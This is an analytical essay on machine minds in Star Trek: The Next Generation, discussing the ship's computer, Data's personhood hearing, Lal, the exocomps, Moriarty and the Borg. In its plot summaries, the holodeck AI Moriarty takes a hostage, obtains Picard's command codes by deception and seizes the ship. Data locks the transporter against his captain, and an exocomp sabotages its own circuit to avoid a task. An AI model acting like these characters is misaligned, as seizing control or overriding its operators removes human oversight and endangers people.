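# Artificial minds in Star Trek: The Next Generation, 1987 to 1994

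## What kinds of machine mind did the show portray?

*Star Trek: The Next Generation* is an American science fiction television series that ran for seven seasons and 178 episodes, from 28 September 1987 to 23 May 1994. Gene Roddenberry created it as a successor to his original *Star Trek* of the 1960s. It is set in the 24th century aboard the *Enterprise*, a starship where about a thousand people live, including families. The *Enterprise* belongs to Starfleet, the exploratory and military service of the Federation, a union of planets that includes Earth. Captain Jean-Luc Picard commands the ship, and most episodes follow him and his senior officers through a single problem, such as an unfamiliar planet, a diplomatic quarrel, a fault in the ship or, quite often, a machine that appears to think.

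Paramount, the studio behind the show, distributed it through first-run syndication, placing new episodes with individual local stations rather than a national network. The reference publisher EBSCO notes in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* that this limited the risk, because if the first thirteen episodes had failed, Paramount could have bundled them with its reruns of the original series. Stations paid in advertising time, and Paramount kept seven of the twelve commercial minutes in each episode to sell nationally. About 210 stations, covering 90 per cent of the United States, signed up. By the fifth season the audience had reached almost 12 million, and more than 30 million people watched the finale. Paramount claimed in its press kit for the finale (1994) that the series consistently ranked among the ten most popular hour-long dramas on television. According to *'Star Trek' Beams Out*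 in The Christian Science Monitor, the studio ended the show because it expected to earn more from films and further spin-offs.

Roddenberry set out the show's premise in his *Writer/Director's Guide* (1987), a handbook for scriptwriters that he finished six months before the first broadcast. Humanity has solved most of its major problems, Earth is a paradise, and engineers now care more about the quality of life than about speed or power. He told writers not to send him mad scientists or "stories in which technology is considered the villain", because people whose lives depend on their machines would hardly be Luddites. He also ruled out plots that break the ship's equipment just to put the crew in danger. The writers soon broke both rules, and a murderous android appeared within four months of the premiere. But the show remained optimistic in that the crew start out at ease with intelligent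 machines and fear one only after it does something alarming.

### The ship's computer and the holodeck

The crew of the *Enterprise* talks every day with two machines, the ship's computer and Data. The computer runs the ship and responds to voice commands. Data is an android, a robot in human shape, who has a name, a rank, friends and a career. People often ask whether Data has a mind, but they never ask this about the computer.

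The difference is hard to see from what the computer can do. In his guide, Roddenberry gave it all recorded human knowledge. It tracks everyone aboard through their communicator badges, recognises voices, withholds information from people without clearance, and starts dealing with routine emergencies before a human could react. It handles loose phrasing and asks sensible questions in return. If someone requests Beethoven's Ninth, it might ask which orchestra and conductor they want. Roddenberry wrote that it "can behave as if it is a fully sentient being". In the show, a sentient being is one with rights, whereas philosophers usually mean a being that can feel. The crew never consider that the computer might have rights or be able to feel.

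The crew speak to the ship's computer without the usual courtesies. Researchers at the University of Toronto studied thousands of lines of the show's dialogue to compare the computer with modern voice assistants, the university reported in *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!* One of them, the doctoral student Benett Axtell, observed in India Education Diary's version of the story that people step into the lift and say "Deck Five" without a "please" or "thank you".

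The computer's voice may help explain why this never seems sinister. Norgard (2024), in *Artificial Life, Divinity, and Mythology in Star Trek*, draws on the media scholar Liz Faber's work about Majel Barrett, Roddenberry's wife, who voiced the computer. Barrett had sounded mechanical in the original series and made the voice warmer and softer for this one. Faber sees the result as a motherly helper, very unlike HAL, the male-voiced computer that kills its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). This is a good explanation of why viewers don't fear the computer, but a weaker one of why they don't think of it as a person. That is probably because it never wants anything, has no plans or grievances, and doesn't talk about its past.

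The same computer also runs the holodeck, a room that can simulate almost any place. An officer calls up a stored program or describes a place aloud, and the computer creates it. Projected light makes objects visible, force fields make them solid, and the computer adds synthesised matter where needed. Control of the ship's gravity also makes skiing possible.

The holodeck also simulates people. The computer gives each character a role, a manner and enough knowledge to suit the story, then works out how the character would reply to whatever the visitor does. The characters range from figures that barely move to ones that can sustain an argument. They have no brains of their own and cannot survive outside the room. In "The Big Goodbye" (1988), two simulated gangsters walk out into the corridor and dissolve. Before Picard leaves the same program, a simulated policeman asks him whether his wife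 and children will still be there once Picard has gone, and Picard admits that he doesn't know.

The moment is touching but awkward. If the policeman's worry is real, then either the ship's computer or something running on it is worrying, and the crew regard that computer as a tool. If the worry is only a performance, the computer can produce a convincing inner life on request, and the crew can no longer rely on conversation to tell who has one. The writers returned to this problem with Moriarty, a holodeck villain who realises he is a simulation.

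The show also portrayed other kinds of machine mind in single episodes. In "The Arsenal of Freedom" (1988), the crew face an automated weapons system that improves after every encounter and has already wiped out the arms dealers who built it. In "Evolution" (1989), nanites, microscopic robots from a school experiment, escape into the ship's computer, multiply, and develop a shared intelligence, and Picard has to make peace with them. In "Emergence" (1994), a web of nodes links the ship's major systems into something like a brain. The main computer, whose voice answers the crew, is not part of the web and remains a piece of equipment. The new mind acts out its intentions through holodeck characters and builds a new life form.

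### Data

Data, played by Brent Spiner, is the ship's second officer and third in command. He graduated from Starfleet Academy. He plays the violin, paints, and writes bad poetry about his cat. His closest friend is the engineer Geordi La Forge.

Data's origins changed after production began. In the guide, Roddenberry had unknown aliens manufacture Data to preserve the memories of a doomed Earth colony. When Data later applied to Starfleet, he "tested out as alive", and its rules forbade it to reject a candidate who did. The episode "Datalore" (January 1988) kept the dead colony, Omicron Theta, and the colonists' memories, but replaced the aliens with Noonien Soong, a discredited human roboticist who built Data in his own likeness. This gave Data something close to a father. Because a human had made him, it also left room for the question, argued at a hearing the following year, of whether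 he could be somebody's property.

Soong's achievement was the positronic brain. The term comes from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, where it was already more of a label than a mechanism, and the show's writers never explained how the brain works. It gives Data an enormous memory and lets him read and calculate far faster than any human. He is also much stronger than his crewmates and needs no sleep, so he takes the night watch. Norgard notes that he is immune to illness, radiation and lack of oxygen, among other things, and that his severed head still works when the crew reattach it after 500 years. According to the fan encyclopaedia Memory Alpha, however, air thick with ions would harm him more than it would a human.

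Soong also gave Data an off switch. In "Datalore", Data reveals it to the ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, and asks her to keep it secret, reasoning that she would do the same if she had one. The scene shows that although Data could overpower anyone aboard, he could be stopped by anyone who knew where to press.

Most of the humour, and a good deal of the sadness, comes from Data's lack of emotion. Roddenberry had originally meant him to inherit the colonists' emotional traits. In "In Theory" (1991), Data writes himself a program for a romance with a crewmate, Jenna D'Sora, who ends the relationship once she realises he is imitating affection. His colleagues find the same fault with his poems and his acting, which are correct but lifeless. Norgard cites the philosopher Rebecca Raphael, who reads the missing emotions as a "disqualifying disability" because Data outperforms humans at nearly everything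 but can't do the one thing required to count as one of them.

The scripts don't explain why Data, who has no feelings, longs to be human, enjoys company and, in Roddenberry's words, "needs very much to be needed". Spiner plays the longing as if Data feels it, though it could be only a goal that steers his behaviour. Viewers can trust the performance and suspect that Data is wrong about himself, or trust Data's own reports and attribute the apparent wistfulness to Spiner's face.

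The crew mostly treat Data as the person he appears to be. In "A Fistful of Datas" (1992), which Roblin discusses in *From Humans to Androids to Holograms*, La Forge is uneasy at the sight of Data's exposed circuits. Data points out that La Forge repairs similar electronics all the time, and La Forge replies that Data isn't just another electronic system. Data's human shape, which the ship's computer lacks, is surely part of the reason. When Data wonders in "Datalore" why Soong gave him a human form, La Forge suggests that it makes him easier for people to relate to.

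"Datalore" also introduces Data's twin, Lore, likewise played by Spiner, whom the crew find in pieces in Soong's laboratory and reassemble. Lore first claims to be the newer and better model, but later tells Data privately that Soong built Lore first and that the colonists grew envious of Lore's perfection. According to DeCandido (2011), in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*, before Soong took him apart, Lore had lured the crystalline entity, a creature that strips whole worlds of life, to Omicron Theta. He now plans to feed the *Enterprise* to it. He switches Data off and takes his place, but the teenager Wesley Crusher recognizes him by a facial tic and his use of contractions. Data's inability to use contractions was a late invention to tell the twins apart, and he had used them in earlier episodes. Data knocks Lore onto the transporter, the ship's teleportation device, and Wesley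 beams him into space.

Data and his twin, Lore, are nearly the same machine. In "Brothers" (1990), Soong tells Data that he was never inferior to Lore and that the only real difference between them was some programming. Yet Lore has humanlike emotions and kills people, which gives reason to question whether Data needs emotion to be complete.

### The wish to be human

In the first episode, Data tells the first officer, William Riker, that he is superior in many ways but "would gladly give it up to be human". Riker calls him Pinocchio, after the wooden puppet who wants to be a real boy. Data states his ambition more carefully in "Data's Day" (1991), in a passage that La Polla quotes in *Data and Baudrillard*. He says that if being human is a way of thinking, acting and feeling, and doesn't depend on being born flesh and blood, he hopes to discover his own humanity one day.

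Some critics find this depressing. Asher-Perrin (2014), in *Star Trek, Why Was This A Good Idea Again?*, argues that Soong made a new species and then decided that "it was only as good as it was human". Data never questions that judgment, and his friends, who laugh when he gets a custom wrong, rarely give him reason to. When the young Data saw no need for clothes, Soong and his wife altered his programming to make him want to wear them. Asher-Perrin compares Data with Spock, the half-human officer of the original series, whose friends were at least teasing him about a human side he really had. Only Picard suggests to Data that he needn't always choose as a human would.

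The scholar Sue Short, whose work Roblin discusses, argues that the series as a whole, despite its liberal talk, always presents humanity as the superior species, an idea she calls "a comforting thought that panders to our own collective ego". Norgard adds that the show's idea of humanity is narrow, since the artificial characters in *Star Trek* tend to prove themselves through the prestige arts of Western culture.

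Roblin contrasts Data with the Doctor, a holographic physician in the later series *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995 to 2001), who wants people to take him seriously but has no great desire to be human. Data's Pinocchio-like wish to be human was therefore a choice, since a machine character could hold an audience without it.

Some autistic viewers have seen themselves in Data. In *I Am Not A Robot*, Katherine Taylor (2021) recognised her own childhood in a character who takes words literally, speaks too formally and learns to laugh by practice, much as she had learned social skills by repetition to pass. She writes that when Data turned down an offer to become human, children like her learned that they didn't have to resemble everyone else to be real.

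The scene supports Taylor's reading a little less than she suggests. She attributes the offer to Q, a nearly all-powerful alien, but in the episode, "Hide and Q" (1987), it comes from Riker, to whom Q has lent his powers. Data agrees that he has always wanted to be human. He refuses because humanity conjured up this way would be an illusion. He is objecting to the gift, and he still wants to be human for the rest of the series.

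The scripts therefore support Asher-Perrin on what Data wants. Taylor's reading is better supported by how Data lives in the meantime. He has his rank and his friends from early on, and neither depends on his success. In "The Offspring" (1990), Data says that the striving matters even though he will never reach the goal. Roddenberry had similarly told Spiner that Data would come very close by the end but not quite get there. In the finale's scenes set 25 years later, Data holds Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge and is still an android.

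## Does the case for Data's personhood hold up?

In "The Measure of a Man", which first aired on 13 February 1989, a Starfleet scientist wants to take Data apart. Data refuses, and a judge has to decide whether he is a person with the right to refuse or a piece of equipment. Picard argues Data's case and wins. His arguments give a good reason to leave Data alone, but they don't show that Data is conscious, and the judge is careful not to say that he is.

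### How the episode came about

Melinda Snodgrass, who wrote the script, had practised law for three years before turning to novels because she loved the law but hated lawyers, according to the note at the end of her essay *Snodgrass Measures "Measure of a Man" On Blu-ray*. Her friend, the novelist George R. R. Martin, was then producing television and suggested she try it. She took her idea from the Dred Scott case of 1857, in which the US Supreme Court held that an enslaved man suing for his freedom could not be a citizen and so had no right to sue. She worried that the parallel was too strong. Martin told her "Never hoard your silver bullet" and persuaded her to use it, according to io9's *How George R.R. Martin's Writing Advice*.

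Melinda Snodgrass wrote the script without a commission. In a 1989 magazine interview reproduced in Trekkie Feminist's *How Melinda Snodgrass got her Trek break*, she said she delivered it to her agent the day before the 1988 writers' strike began and everything stopped. The strike left the studio short of scripts. In October, two months after it ended, co-executive producer Maurice Hurley bought hers, and he soon hired her as story editor.

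Roddenberry then objected. In a Blu-ray commentary quoted in the M0vie Blog's *Star Trek* review (2014), Snodgrass recalls him telling her that the 24th century has no lawyers and that "Data would be delighted to be dissected". She answered that in that case they had no script, and rang Hurley, who talked to Roddenberry. She never found out what changed his mind. In a blog comment reproduced in Siegler's *The Measure of a Man* (2024), she adds that Roddenberry "nearly killed" the episode because people with criminal intentions in his future "had their minds made right", an idea she found chilling. Both accounts come from Snodgrass, and Roddenberry's side is missing.

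About 11 per cent of American households with a television watched the first broadcast, one of the season's highest ratings. The Writers Guild of America nominated the script for an award (StarTrek.com, *Taking Measure of "The Measure of a Man"*, 2019).

### The hearing

Commander Bruce Maddox, a robotics expert, sat on the committee that considered Data's application to Starfleet Academy and cast the only vote against him, arguing that Data was not sentient. Maddox has since built a positronic brain but can't get it to work. He plans to copy Data's memories into a computer, dismantle him, learn how Soong made Data's brain work and build enough androids to put one on every ship. He promises to reassemble Data afterwards with his memories intact.

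Data questions Maddox on the details and decides that Maddox doesn't know enough to carry out the procedure safely. Data also expects the facts in his memory to survive, but not what he calls their flavour. He compares this to poker, where he had known all the rules and still lost to a bluff.

Picard can see what Starfleet would gain. La Forge, who is blind, wears a visor that gives him better sight than human eyes, so Data asks why Starfleet doesn't make every officer swap their eyes for visors. Picard looks away, and Data concludes that he is being treated differently because he isn't human. Nobody repeats this argument in court, although it is one of the best in the episode.

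Data resigns to escape the transfer, and Maddox replies that property can't resign. Captain Phillipa Louvois, the legal officer at the starbase where the *Enterprise* has docked, looks up the law and agrees with Maddox. She relies on the Acts of Cumberland, a statute about three hundred years old. The legal column *At the Brink* points out that these acts predate the Federation by about a century, so they might persuade a Federation court but could hardly bind it.

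Picard challenges the ruling. Louvois has no staff, so she appoints Picard to defend Data and Riker to argue against him. Riker refuses until she explains that her first ruling will stand if there is no prosecutor. She also warns him that if he holds back, she will end the hearing immediately, because "Data is a toaster."

Riker therefore argues the case as well as he can. He has Data bend a steel bar, then removes Data's forearm and shows it to the court. He describes Data as a man's idea, built to serve human needs, with responses "dictated by an elaborate software program written by a man". Then he presses Data's off switch, and Data slumps forward. "Pinocchio is broken," Riker says, using his old nickname for Data against him.

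The Legal Geeks' *The Enterprise Precedent* (2012) compares Riker's case with Chief Justice Roger Taney's opinion in Dred Scott. The legal question is similar, since in both cases someone whom the law treats as property claims a right against the owner. But the evidence is very different, because there is real doubt about whether Data can think and feel, while nobody in 1857 had an honest reason to doubt that Dred Scott could.

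During a recess, Picard talks to Guinan (Whoopi Goldberg), who runs the ship's bar. She says that an army of Datas would be very valuable, and that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do their dirty work. Picard realises that she is talking about slavery.

Back in court, Picard concedes that Data is a machine built by a human, but argues that humans are also machines made by other humans. He asks Data why he packed his medals when he resigned. Data can give no logical purpose and says he just wanted them. Data also packed a holographic portrait of Tasha Yar, a dead crewmate who had once been his lover, because she was special to him.

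Picard calls Maddox, who says that sentience requires intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard asks Maddox to prove that Picard is sentient, and Maddox calls the request absurd. Maddox accepts that Data is intelligent, because Data can learn, understand and cope with new situations. To show that Data is self-aware, Picard asks him what he is doing. Data replies that he is taking part in a hearing to determine his rights and status, and that he could lose his right to choose and perhaps his life. Picard repeats the phrases "my rights", "my status" and "my life" to Maddox.

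Finally, Picard gets Maddox to say that he would build thousands of androids if necessary. Picard asks whether thousands of Datas would be a race, and what Data would be if he had even the smallest degree of consciousness. He puts the second question to Maddox, Riker and Louvois in turn, and none of them answers.

### Does Data meet the three criteria?

Picard's case contains two separate arguments. The one about sentience goes roughly like this:

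1. A being that is intelligent, self-aware and conscious is sentient, and a sentient being has rights.
2. Data is intelligent.
3. Data is self-aware.
4. Nobody can tell whether Data is conscious.
5. Therefore nobody can say that he has no rights, and the court should not treat him as property.

Data's intelligence is hard to dispute, but his self-awareness is less certain, because Picard's evidence for it in court is mostly that Data says "my" a few times. The Sci-Fi Christian's *The Great TNG@25 Theology Trek* (2012) points out that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, used personal pronouns too. Riker had already objected that a program dictates Data's responses. If so, Data's use of "my life" may show only what Soong's program produces.

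In his *Star Trek* rewatch, DeCandido complains that Riker gets no chance to cross-examine Maddox and never makes a closing argument. He considers this a small flaw in a fine episode, but it leaves Picard's evidence untested at its weakest point.

Data still has a much better claim than ELIZA, which would have printed "I" whatever was going on around it. He correctly describes an unfamiliar situation, works out what he could lose, and has already given up his career to avoid that loss. He evidently keeps track of himself and acts on what he finds. It doesn't matter much that a program makes this possible, since brain cells make it possible in humans.

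Maddox's definition of self-awareness, being *conscious* of one's own existence and actions, is ambiguous. If he means that it feels like something to be Data, Picard can't establish self-awareness without first establishing consciousness. He could instead mean only that Data monitors and can report on himself. Data easily meets that standard, but this doesn't show the court whether he feels anything.

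A philosopher writing in The Conversation makes much the same distinction. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like from the inside, such as the smell of a rose. Access consciousness is the ability to use information to reason, report and act. People with blindsight can have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. They say they see nothing on one side but can still pick up a pen there when asked. The philosopher suggests that Data is always like this, fully able to use what he perceives but probably feeling none of it.

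Another question in the essay is whether Data might suffer without feeling pain, for example if a damaged limb kept him from saving a crewmate. Counting this as suffering seems too generous. A thermostat in a room with an open window also fails to reach its target temperature, and nobody thinks it suffers. To suffer, Data would have to care about the outcome, and whether he cares about anything is the point in dispute.

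### Who has to prove what?

When Picard asks Maddox to prove that Picard is sentient, he is raising an old philosophical puzzle, the problem of other minds. Each of us has direct knowledge of only one mind. Introna (2003), in *The 'measure of a man' and the ethics of machines*, notes that people get around the puzzle by the intuition that because they have certain capacities, other humans probably do too. This intuition gives no guidance about androids. So although Maddox can't prove that either Picard or Data is sentient, he has better evidence for Picard, and Picard has shown only that proof is too much to ask for.

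If neither side can prove its case, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Louvois begins by putting it on Data, who is property unless Picard can show otherwise. There is a good case for putting it on Maddox instead, because he wants to do something dangerous and perhaps irreversible to someone who objects, and courts usually demand more from the side that wants to take away life or liberty.

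One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. If Data is only a machine and Louvois frees him, Starfleet loses time on a research project. It may also lose people whom androids could have replaced on dangerous missions, as Introna acknowledges. If Data is a person and she hands him over, Maddox may destroy him, and Starfleet may go on to own thousands like him. So even a modest chance that Data is conscious is enough reason to refuse. Picard never states this principle outright, but his conclusion doesn't follow without it.

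One objection is that such caution has no obvious limit. Nobody can measure consciousness in the ship's computer either, and Maddox says that Starfleet would never let the computer refuse a refit. But unlike Data, the computer has never tried to refuse. We could therefore give the benefit of the doubt only to machines that show intelligence and signs of self-awareness. That seems to me a reasonable rule of thumb, but it would create a problem for the crew, because the holodeck policeman who worried about his wife and children might qualify too.

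### Would a thousand Datas be slaves?

Picard's other argument begins with Guinan's remark:

1. If Data is property, Starfleet may copy him and own the copies.
2. Thousands of copies would be a race.
3. Owning a race and making it work is slavery, which is wrong.
4. Therefore the court should not rule that Data is property.

Picard's argument about slavery is more stirring than his other argument, but weaker. Thousands of identical toasters would not be a race, and owning them would not be slavery. Owning thousands of copies of Data would be slavery only if they were persons, so Picard has to assume that Data is a person, which is what he is trying to prove.

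Guinan's argument works better as support for caution than as proof that Data is a person, because it offers no evidence about what goes on inside him. If Data might be a person, then building and owning thousands of androids like him could repeat the same wrong thousands of times. The history Guinan invokes also gives a reason to distrust Starfleet's judgment, since people who profit from others' labour have often decided that the labourers don't count. Starfleet stands to gain a great deal from owning androids, and a Starfleet officer is deciding the case.

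Picard makes too little of a third argument, that Starfleet has already treated Data as a person. When Riker offers to skip the list of Data's decorations, Picard insists that the court hear it. Introna takes the point further, arguing that Starfleet gave Data duties, held him responsible for them and rewarded him for doing them well, and distinguished between person and machine only when he objected to something. Medals alone prove little, since armies have decorated dogs and pigeons that they owned, but Starfleet also put Data in command of people. The academy committee had also heard Maddox's view of Data and outvoted him.

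### What Louvois decided

Louvois rules that Data is a machine, that he is not the property of Starfleet, and that he "has the freedom to choose". He can therefore refuse Maddox's procedure, and does so at once.

Louvois says the real issue is whether Data has a soul, which neither side had argued about. She says she doesn't know whether he has one, or whether she does, and she wants him to be free to explore the question. She does not rule that he is conscious, or even that he is sentient by Maddox's definition. She also doesn't address other androids, or what rights Data has beyond choosing whether to undergo Maddox's procedure.

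Louvois gives no legal reason for getting from "I don't know" to "not property". The argument for caution would supply one, and it is probably the best defence of her decision. A less flattering possible explanation is her history with Picard. They were once romantically involved, she once prosecuted him, and she agrees to have dinner with him after the verdict. Trek Report's *TNG* recap raises the possibility that this helped Data's side. She was also reviewing her own earlier ruling, with a prosecutor who was the defence counsel's subordinate and the defendant's friend. A real court would have tried hard to avoid these conflicts of interest.

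### A human measure

Introna's deeper complaint is that Data wins by resembling his judges. Humans choose the criteria, and they choose ones they already meet. If androids were the majority, he suggests, they might decide that moral standing requires a reusable body. Data hardly gets to speak in court except to answer questions. He makes his best argument earlier, in private, when he tells Maddox that Soong "added to the substance of the universe" by creating him, and that something unique would be lost if the experiment destroyed him. Introna thinks the hearing should have focused on that argument.

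Introna finds one hint of a less human-centred ethics in Picard's suggestion that if androids are expendable, humans may be too. But Introna was working from an early script, and the line is missing from that exchange in the broadcast version. Picard still warns that others will judge humanity by how it treats the new race, but this makes the matter largely about humans.

The criticism of the hearing is fair, though a standard devised by humans need not favour only humans. A standard based on the capacity to feel pain, for instance, also protects dogs. Introna's alternative is harder to use. He wants people to stop ranking beings and to treat everything as worthy of moral consideration from the start, without claiming that a person and a chair count equally. He accepts that this leaves people on uncertain ground and considers that a strength. But Louvois had to rule that day, and Introna's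 approach would not have told her how.

### The ruling in later episodes

In "The Offspring" (12 March 1990), Data builds another android, Lal, using transfers from his own brain, and regards her as his daughter. He lets her choose her sex and appearance. Picard is alarmed that Data didn't consult him first, and Data replies that he hasn't seen other crew members consult the captain before having children.

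Admiral Haftel then arrives to take Lal to a Starfleet research centre without her father. His case has some merit, since Data and Lal are the only two known working androids of their kind and the *Enterprise* regularly comes under fire. But Lal wants to stay, and Data refuses to give her up. When Haftel orders Data to hand her over, Picard countermands the order, telling the admiral that he accepts the androids' sentience but ignores "their personal liberties and freedom".

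Some viewers have objected that Picard had already won this argument. DeCandido replies that changing the law doesn't change attitudes, and compares Lal's position with that of former slaves in the United States after the Civil War. A simpler answer is that Louvois had ruled only that Data could choose for himself, which left open the status of a second android and Data's rights as a parent. Neither question is settled, because Lal's fear of separation overwhelms her brain and she dies after telling Data that she loves him. If her fear is real, a brain derived from Data's can support feeling, which is better evidence for his personhood than anything Picard had in court.

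"The Quality of Life" (16 November 1992) has Data defend other machines as Picard once defended him. Dr Farallon, an engineer, has built exocomps, small flying repair robots that learn from each job. One of them refuses to enter a tunnel that explodes soon afterwards. Data finds that it had burned out its own control circuit and repaired it later, apparently to protect itself. The crew test the idea by faking the same danger, but the exocomp carries on working and seems to fail the test. Data repeats the test many times and discovers that the exocomp had recognised the danger was fake, finished the repair and then fixed the false warning signal as well.

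The exocomp test is in some ways a better experiment than the questioning of Data. Exocomps can't talk, so nobody can mistake a figure of speech for self-awareness. They might still feel nothing, since an engineer could design a machine to avoid damage. DeCandido objects that Data spends the episode asking whether exocomps are alive when he should be asking whether they are sentient, since a virus is also alive. DeCandido is right about the wording, but the exocomps' behaviour in the test is evidence of more than life.

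The episode also shows caution about machine life putting people in danger, which the hearing never did. Radiation traps Picard and La Forge on a mining station, and the quickest way to save them is to disable the exocomps' ability to refuse and send them in as bombs. Data locks the transporter to prevent this, risking the lives of his captain and his best friend to protect machines that only might be alive. He offers to go himself, though it would kill him. Riker then proposes giving the exocomps a choice. They replace the plan with their own, which saves both men and two of the three exocomps, while the third stays behind to make the rescue possible. The script therefore never makes Data let two people die to protect machines that might not be alive.

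## What dangers did the show see in machine minds?

In the episodes about machine rights, the machines endanger people mainly by refusing to do something. Moriarty and the Borg are more dangerous because they take control. Moriarty is a holodeck character who comes to life through a badly worded request and then seizes the *Enterprise*. The Borg are part organism and part machine, joined in a group mind called the Collective, and they absorb whatever they can use, including people.

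### An opponent for Data

"Elementary, Dear Data" first aired on 5 December 1988, ten weeks before the hearing on Data's status. In it, Data and La Forge play Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson on the holodeck. Data has memorised every Holmes story, so he solves the case at once and spoils the game. Katherine Pulaski, the ship's doctor that season, tells La Forge that Data could never solve a mystery he hadn't read. Data asks the computer for a new mystery, but it only splices old plots together, and he recognises the pieces.

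La Forge then asks for a mystery with an opponent capable of defeating Data, when he meant to say Holmes. A very clever Victorian would have been enough to outwit Holmes, but this villain has to match an android who knows how the ship works. According to Fandom's summary, the request triggered an override of the holodeck's controls and gave Professor Moriarty, Holmes's great enemy, access to the ship's computer and its libraries. Reactor's account adds that the computer had to make Moriarty sentient for him to be worthy of Data. The bridge crew notice a brief power surge but don't investigate it.

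Moriarty learns to summon the "arch", the holodeck's control panel, by hearing La Forge call for it. He kidnaps Pulaski and hands Data a drawing of the *Enterprise*, which no character from 1890s London should be able to produce. The crew can't shut the program down, and attacking the simulated characters could kill Pulaski. Moriarty offers her tea and scones while he questions her about the ship. He builds a device that controls the ship's tilt and uses it to make the ship lurch.

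Picard goes in to talk to Moriarty, who says that he has outgrown the villain he began as and that thinking is enough to make him alive. He wants only to go on existing. Picard replies that nothing made on the holodeck can survive outside it. Moriarty accepts this, releases Pulaski and gives up control of the ship. Picard promises that the computer will store him and that the Federation will look for a way to bring him out. Daniel Davis, who played Moriarty, described him as having "the power of a villain, but the mind of a human being" in an interview quoted in StarTrek.com's *28 Years Later... It's Still "Elementary, Dear Data"* (2016).

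La Forge blames himself too harshly for getting one word wrong. The computer is supposed to ask which orchestra someone wants for Beethoven's Ninth, so it could have asked whether he really meant Data. It could also have made Moriarty clever without giving him control of the ship. Instead, to make a game harder, it created what seems to be a new person with the power to endanger everyone aboard. No safeguard stopped Moriarty, and the crew survived because he turned out to be reasonable.

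The writers originally had Picard lie to Moriarty. Maurice Hurley, the co-executive producer, explained the discarded ending in an interview quoted in Newbold's *"Elementary, Dear Data" Turns 30*. Picard knew that Moriarty could leave the holodeck, because Data had carried Moriarty's drawing out and it hadn't vanished, but he told Moriarty that leaving was impossible. Fandom reports that Roddenberry cut this ending because it made Picard look deceitful, while Hurley thought it made him look clever. The broadcast version never explains why the drawing survives, but Picard's promise in it is sincere, so he owes Moriarty a real attempt to keep it.

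### A ship inside a ship

Moriarty returned four years later, in "Ship in a Bottle" (January 1993). The delay came from a dispute with the estate of Arthur Conan Doyle, which still held rights in the Holmes stories.

Reginald Barclay, an anxious engineer, finds Moriarty in protected memory while fixing a fault that has made a left-handed holodeck character right-handed. Moriarty tells him he was aware of time passing in storage. Picard apologises and says he had no idea. He insists that the Federation's best minds have tried and failed to free Moriarty, who doesn't believe him.

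The rest of the plot takes place on three levels. They confused even the writing staff, and one of the writers, Ronald D. Moore, had to draw them as nested boxes, according to TrekCore:

1. The real *Enterprise*, with Riker on the bridge.
2. A simulated *Enterprise*, which Moriarty runs on the real ship's holodeck.
3. Another simulated *Enterprise*, which Picard runs on the simulated holodeck inside Moriarty's version.

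When Moriarty appears to walk out of the holodeck by force of will, Picard, Data and Barclay have actually followed him into a simulation of the Enterprise. There he asks Picard to bring out Countess Regina Bartholomew, a character created to be the love of his life, and to make her conscious too. Picard refuses to create another such being before anyone understands the first. The ship's controls then stop responding. Two planets are about to collide nearby, and Moriarty gives the crew five hours to find a way to free the Countess before the collision destroys the ship.

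The simulated La Forge tells Picard that he has found a way to regain control, and Picard speaks his command codes aloud, but nothing happens. Data has already found that the transporter kept no record of a test he had just run. He now notices that La Forge is using the wrong hand, and realises that they never left the holodeck. Picard has given his codes to Moriarty, who uses them to seize the real ship and orders Riker to beam him and the Countess off the holodeck.

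Picard responds with the same trick. He builds level three and tells the Countess about a supposed way to make the transporter work on holodeck matter, knowing she will tell Moriarty. Moriarty tries it and believes he and the Countess have reached the real *Enterprise*. He demands a shuttlecraft, flies away with her and hands back control of the ship. Barclay then moves the program into a separate device with enough memory for a lifetime of travel.

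DeCandido admires the episode, but points out in his *Star Trek* rewatch that Data could see through holodeck illusions in the very first episode and should have noticed this one. The ending also closely resembles the one that Roddenberry, who died in 1991, had rejected, since Picard again wins by deceiving Moriarty about what is real.

### Mercy or imprisonment?

Troi, the ship's counsellor, says that Picard has given Moriarty what he wanted. Picard suggests that the crew's own world might be a simulation running in a device on somebody's table. Barclay, left alone, says "Computer, end program" to check, and nothing happens.

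Moriarty is certainly better off than he was in storage. He has a companion, things to explore and no idea that anything is wrong. Earlier he had told Picard that he couldn't bear to be left "trapped in a world I know to be nothing but illusion" (TrekCore, *Episode Quotes*). Picard's solution leaves him in the illusion without his knowing it. If Moriarty had objected only to knowing that his world was an illusion, this might count as kindness, but he had asked for the real world, and he risked his life and everyone else's to reach it.

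The device is therefore a prison, though a comfortable one. The deception is justified while Moriarty controls the ship, because hundreds of people could die. Once he gives back control, the emergency is over and Picard has time to consider what to do with him, but nobody suggests telling him the truth or continuing to look for a way out. The Countess is put in the device too. If Moriarty has made her conscious, as he says, she is imprisoned for life mainly because he loves her.

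The device could also create more minds like Moriarty's. To keep him entertained for a lifetime, it will need to simulate interesting people for him to meet, and the computer produced Moriarty himself when La Forge asked it for a worthy opponent in a game.

Moriarty's case for a hearing was at least as good as Data's. He is intelligent by design and understands what he is. He also appears to have strong feelings, which Data lacks. In his first episode, Troi, who can sense emotions, detected a "unifying force" on the holodeck that led Data to suspect a consciousness there. Nobody offered the court comparable evidence about Data. However, the computer can make its characters behave convincingly whether or not they feel anything, so Moriarty's speeches are weaker evidence of feeling than they seem.

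Moriarty's crimes explain why Picard tricked him, but not why he got no hearing, since a human hijacker would normally get a trial. Unlike Data, he had no rank, no service record and no captain willing to argue for him. Even Data didn't speak up for him, although two months earlier, in "The Quality of Life", Data had risked Picard's life to protect the exocomps. A hearing would also have raised the awkward possibility that any officer could create a person by asking the computer for a good enough story.

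### From insects to cyborgs

Hurley first imagined the Borg as insects. He wanted a formidable enemy to replace the Ferengi, traders whom audiences had found too comical to fear, and planned to introduce it at the end of the first season. The 1988 writers' strike disrupted that plan. Insects proved too expensive, so the producers made the Borg cyborgs, part organic and part machine, but kept the hive. Even this cheaper version pushed "Q Who" $50,000 over budget, mostly because of the costumes, according to TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes*.

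The Borg, the show's most famous machine threat, began as a story about a hive, and the machinery was added later. The costume designer, Durinda Rice Wood, recalls in Forgotten Trek's *Creating the Borg* that the producers wanted something cold, emotionless and "like an automaton". She gave each Borg different mechanical parts, reasoning that their bodies would wear out unevenly, as one person's hip fails before another's.

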